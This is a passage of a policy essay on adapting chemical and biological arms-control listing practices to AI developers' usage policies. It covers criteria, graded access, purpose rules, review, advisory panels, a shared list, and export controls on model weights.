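Developers could still match the burden to the risk. Wybitul puts the cost of a basic identity check at under $2 per user, so less sensitive categories need not involve a security department. OpenAI's biodefence programme gives the developers it selects free access, but they must still complete the paperwork. University laboratories may be able to rely on their institution's existing policies and staff, which an independent start-up does not have.

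## Which listing practices could AI developers adopt, and where does the comparison fail?

AI developers could adopt six practices from the chemical and biological lists: published criteria, graded duties, a purpose rule, scheduled review, outside scientific advice and a common core list. Each would help on a hosted service, where the developer sees requests and can withdraw access, but would do little for an open-weight model after release.

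Earlier proposals to borrow from arms control mostly concern treaties or research rules, not usage policies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for an international AI agreement from five cases, including the OPCW, the BWC and Wassenaar. Its findings on voting and verification also apply to lists that companies might share.

### Published criteria

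A usage policy lists what the developer forbids, but not what evidence led to a ban or what would end it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight", as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). If developers published their criteria, outsiders could check each decision against them, though this would not make the decisions democratic.

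*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) offers a set of categories that AI developers could use. It rewords for generative AI the seven categories that US biosecurity advisers drew up to identify dangerous research. For example, the category for making a vaccine ineffective now covers outpacing countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software. The category for changing which hosts a pathogen can infect now covers lowering costs so that more people can misuse a model. The paper concludes that research on generative AI as a whole meets the criteria.

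If all generative AI falls within these categories, they cannot help a developer decide which uses to forbid. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge that the original guidelines had little lasting effect on science, partly because they told scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". The Australia Group's four factors are a better model because governments apply them to one item at a time and consider whether a control would work.

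Writing criteria takes little effort, but a developer would then have to record its reasons for each entry and defend any departure from its own test. Stated reasons usually include facts that outsiders can dispute, so they provide some check even though a company can make loose criteria fit whatever it has already decided. For example, CDC dropped its plan to list four hantaviruses after commenters challenged its figures on infectious dose.

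Criteria for removing restrictions would be especially valuable in biology. The public would blame a developer for helping an attacker, but would probably never hear about a vaccine that its filter had delayed, so the developer has more reason to keep a restriction than to drop it.

### Graded duties

Under a flat ban, a developer has to either refuse a virologist or risk helping an attacker. Access programmes for vetted scientists can avoid this choice. In its special access programme, OpenAI lets its models give approved institutions more detail on dual-use subjects while still blocking content associated with weaponisation. The CWC similarly combines graded duties for scheduled chemicals with an absolute ban on weapons. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) also draws on precedents from the life sciences.

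These grades are mostly missing from the usage policies themselves. A policy could state which subjects are open to everyone, which require an identity check and which require an approved project. The checks would take money and staff time, and small laboratories would find the requirements hardest to meet.

An attacker could evade graded AI restrictions by splitting a forbidden project into parts that each look harmless. Chemical thresholds largely avoid this weakness because inspectors can add up what a plant makes in a year, whereas AI developers have no comparable way to total a user's questions. Developers can partly counter the problem by reviewing an account's whole history, and Anthropic prohibits coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. But no single company would see the full project if the attacker divided it among different companies' models.

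### A purpose rule behind the list

All the policies in Klyman's survey ban illegal content, which covers weapons indirectly. An explicit rule based on purpose would prohibit help with any biological or chemical weapon, even if no list entry describes the method. It could also permit medical and protective work that a literal reading of an entry would forbid. Anthropic already makes this kind of exception for authorised security testing.

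Staff would have to judge purposes, and an attacker can easily claim a good one. In 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to scientists who had evaded its regional restrictions and tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company was still unsure what the scientists intended.

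The CWC requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the owner's stated purpose, so the owner's word alone is not enough. A developer could similarly check whether an applicant has the laboratory, funding and safety approval the stated project would need. These checks take too long for everyday requests, so a purpose rule would have to supplement specific entries and filters rather than replace them.

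### Scheduled review and emergencies

Anthropic revises its policy yearly, but the policy commits the company only to updating it as technology and risks change. No entry has a date by which the company must justify it again.

Developers can already act quickly in an emergency, but they don't have to justify their actions afterward, as officials do after an emergency listing. When CDC listed the laboratory-made coronavirus hybrids by interim rule, it still had to publish a final rule. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and narrowed the block in August 2026, but no outside rule required that change. A developer could commit to publishing its reasons within, say, 90 days of any emergency restriction, and to narrowing or ending any restriction it cannot defend.

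A deadline could backfire if a necessary safeguard lapsed because staff were busy. To prevent this, the restriction could stay in place after a missed deadline while the case went to outside reviewers. CDC's overdue select agent review showed that missing a deadline must have some consequence. Reviews also take up customers' time, because they have to check their products against each new text.

### Outside scientific advice

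Developers need specialist knowledge to decide where ordinary virology or toxicology becomes dangerous. Anthropic consulted outside experts when it rewrote the rules for its biology filter, but its announcement does not name them or describe their advice. A standing panel could give technical advice and leave the decision to the company, just as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board gives advice and leaves decisions to governments.

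The company would have to pay for the panel, wait for its advice and show it confidential material. Wasil and colleagues expect a similar conflict between transparency and secrecy in any international agreement on AI. They also suggest that an AI institution may struggle to recruit good technical staff if its only role is policing.

A panel that the company chooses and pays might approve whatever the company already wants. Biologists also have an interest in looser rules, as the *Brucella* comments showed. Publishing the members' names, interests and advice would reduce both problems but not remove them.

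Access to evidence may matter more than independence. In 2011, the OPCW's board could not establish which chemicals were novichoks because governments that knew more kept their information secret. An AI panel would have the same difficulty if it saw only the public policy, so it would also need test results, error rates and examples of blocked requests.

### A common core list

Anthropic's weapons section has six detailed entries, while OpenAI covers the subject in one line. Someone banned by one company can try another. A shared list would give all participating developers the same minimum set of prohibitions.

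According to Evans, governments may add items to the export control lists they agree on together, but generally may not remove any. The same rule would suit a list shared by AI developers, because a developer with a more capable model could be stricter than the others.

The voting rule would matter because, as Wasil and colleagues warn, requiring consensus can cause gridlock, as in Wassenaar. They note that the OPCW's Executive Council generally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority and reserves some seats for countries with advanced chemical industries. A group of AI developers could similarly guarantee seats to the leading companies without giving any of them a veto. It would also need members from outside the industry, because large developers could otherwise write rules that mainly burden smaller rivals. An agreement among competitors to refuse certain customers might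 also raise questions under competition law.

A group of AI developers could not bind companies that stayed out, and attackers could use those companies' models. The Australia Group cannot bind non-members either, yet many have adopted its lists. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW encourages membership by supporting peaceful uses of chemistry. A developers' group could likewise offer its members examples for training filters, since small companies lack such examples.

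Members could also warn one another about banned users, much as Australia Group governments consult before approving a sale that another has refused. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company already shares some intelligence with industry partners. Shared warnings would help against an attacker who splits a project among several companies' models. However, a mistaken suspicion at one company could shut an innocent scientist out of all of them, so the system would need a joint appeal procedure.

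### One entry redrafted

The last item in Anthropic's weapons section, in force since 12 November 2026, shows how some of these practices could work. It prohibits modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality, transmissibility and several other properties. The Australia Group's factors can be applied to this item, although the group did not write them for uses of software.

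**Past use or attempts.** Anthropic's September 2026 report described five cases of dual-use biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on changing how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The virus is carried by mosquitoes and causes severe pain and fever. Anthropic accepted that such research could lead to better vaccines. The case shows demand for the prohibited activity but does not establish a weapons purpose, so this factor is only partly met.

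**Potential for weapons use** depends on the model. Ortutay reports that Anthropic judged its 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, but the entry applies equally to both the older and the current models.

**Whether a control would hinder weapons work.** Scientists can write grant applications without AI, so refusing to help with them would barely slow a weapons programme. Refusing to help design experiments could slow it more, unless another model offers the same help.

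**Whether a control is practical.** The policy section does not define "agents". Read literally, the entry covers a chemist making a pesticide break down faster, since that adjusts its persistence in the environment. Anthropic is unlikely to enforce it that way, but a careful customer cannot be sure.

The entry therefore has a reasonable case for inclusion, but it needs clearer limits. The right-hand column below is an illustration, and no company has proposed it.

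| Part | Current entry | Illustrative redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Work to adjust or optimise any of the named properties | Work intended or reasonably likely to make a pathogen, toxin or toxic chemical more harmful to people, livestock or crops, or harder to detect or treat, whether or not an official list names it |
| Threshold | None | Specific help with planning, carrying out or interpreting such work; general education stays open. Stricter checks apply to models that can help experts, according to the developer's tests |
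| Exception | None in the weapons section; users may apply separately for adjusted safeguards | Medical, protective or agricultural research by a verified organisation, for a named project with safety approval; no exception for weapons |
| Evidence | None in the entry | A yearly public summary of capability tests, confirmed misuse and estimated wrongful blocks |
| Review date | None | 12 November 2027, or 90 days after an emergency change |

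The new scope would normally exclude weakening a virus for a vaccine or making a pesticide less persistent. It would include the chikungunya proposal, because the work could make the virus more harmful. A genuine vaccine laboratory could still apply for the exception. The scientist in Anthropic's case would have had to name an institution and show that it had approved the project.

Evans argues that a good definition must be understandable, exclude harmless items, avoid becoming a blueprint and last at least as long as it takes to revise the list. The redraft names no techniques, so it reveals little that could serve as a blueprint. It is weaker on clarity, because "reasonably likely" still calls for expert judgement and scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce. The safety approval in the exception shows that a laboratory has planned for accidents, but it does not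 show that its staff have good intentions.

### When is a broader entry worth its cost?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. A broader entry prevents more harm than it causes when:

*a × q × H × s > n × c*

Here *a* is the number of attackers a year whom only the broader entry would catch, and *q* is how much the model's help raises each one's chance of carrying out an attack. *H* is the harm from an attack, and *s* is the chance that blocking the request removes that extra risk. *n* is the number of additional legitimate requests the broader entry blocks each year, and *c* is the average harm from each block.

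Suppose there is one such attacker a year, the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and an attack would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is then $10 million a year. Suppose also that each blocked legitimate request costs $5 in lost time.

| Case | Legitimate requests blocked | Cost of blocks | Chance that blocking works | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model elsewhere | 1,000,000 | $5 million | 80% | $8 million | $3 million gain |
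| Comparable open-weight model available | 1,000,000 | $5 million | 10% | $1 million | $4 million loss |
| Same, with a more precise filter | 150,000 | $0.75 million | 10% | $1 million | $0.25 million gain |

The third case assumes that the developer cuts wrongful blocks by 85% without missing the attacker. That figure matches the reported fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks, which included both correct and wrongful blocks.

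In this example, a broad entry loses most of its value once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but a more precise filter can make even a weak control worthwhile.

The result also depends heavily on rare events. If an attack could cause a pandemic costing trillions of dollars, the formula would favour blocking almost anything. But the $5 figure omits rare losses caused by blocking. If one of the million blocked requests delayed a treatment and caused $10 million in harm, the gain in the first case would become a $7 million loss. A developer could not settle what to block with this formula, but it could publish its assumptions so that biologists and security experts could challenge them.

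### Where the comparison fails

**Uses are harder to observe than materials.** An inspector can sample the contents of a drum, but an AI developer usually sees only what the user types. Wasil and colleagues consider verification essential to an international agreement. They cite the OPCW's power to launch a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, whereas an AI company has no right to enter a customer's laboratory.

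A hosted service has one advantage over an export licence, because the developer can watch how a customer uses the model and cut off access at any time. Evans points out that a completed export cannot be undone, and a licensing officer has to predict how the buyer will behave for years. A developer loses this advantage when it releases the model's weights.

**Developers have fewer enforcement powers than governments.** A government can search premises and prosecute people, while a developer can only refuse service, sue or report a suspected crime. A developer also competes with others for the customers whose use it has to restrict. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that governments enforce dual-use research rules largely through public funding, which gives them little leverage over privately funded AI companies. But a company can close an account without needing other parties to agree, whereas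 international enforcement can be blocked. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia's vetoes in the Security Council obstructed action over Syria's chemical weapons.

**A detailed public list may inform attackers.** Evans warns that a precise description of controlled equipment can amount to a blueprint, though knowing that phosgene is on a schedule does not help anyone make it. AI filters have a different problem, because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a filter can reword a request and try again.

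This is a good reason to keep filter rules and test examples confidential, but not the criteria or the scope of an entry. In 2014, Evans noted that only one of three export control groups with technical handbooks had made its handbook public, and suggested that governments might value some ambiguity. The US government has since published a handbook for the Australia Group's lists. A developer could likewise publish the policy and show the more sensitive rules only to outside reviewers.

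**Models change faster than chemicals.** Phosgene is no more toxic than it was in the First World War, but Anthropic's assurance about its 2025 models no longer held for the models it offered in 2026. Evans writes that revising an export list takes months or years, while people can develop new applications for programmable technology in days or weeks. An entry on an AI list could last longer if it named abilities that a developer can test instead of specific models.

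### Listing the model instead of the use

Governments can avoid some of these problems by controlling the model itself. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* reports that in 2024 no widely accepted multilateral list explicitly named advanced AI as dual-use. Several lists covered software for developing weapons, but Wassenaar and the EU exempted software generally available to the public, and it was unclear how these rules applied to a model with many purposes.

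In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that put the weights of certain advanced models on its export control list. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, except those with published weights. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it.

The threshold was based on the computing used to train a model, which is easier to measure than a user's intentions but is not a measure of how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing. Export control officials had the same problem with the limits they set on computers, which newer machines kept exceeding.

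On 12 June 2026, the department instead used a company-specific order, a form of catch-all control. The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented.

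Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that other developers might need ways to check users' nationality. An exporter can hold back one shipment, but a developer that cannot tell which users are foreign may have to shut down the whole service.

The order ended on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the withdrawal after officials evaluated the risk of diversion, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government acted much faster than any list amendment would allow, but legitimate users lost access before they could comment.

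A narrower rule could require a licence to send a model's weights abroad but let foreign customers use the model through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The June order covered access as well as transfers. Under the narrower rule, Anthropic would probably not have had to shut out its customers, because they never receive the weights.

The 2025 rule's exemption for published weights was practical, because an export licence would achieve little for a model that anyone can already download. But the exemption also meant that the rule did not cover the models over which developers have the least control.
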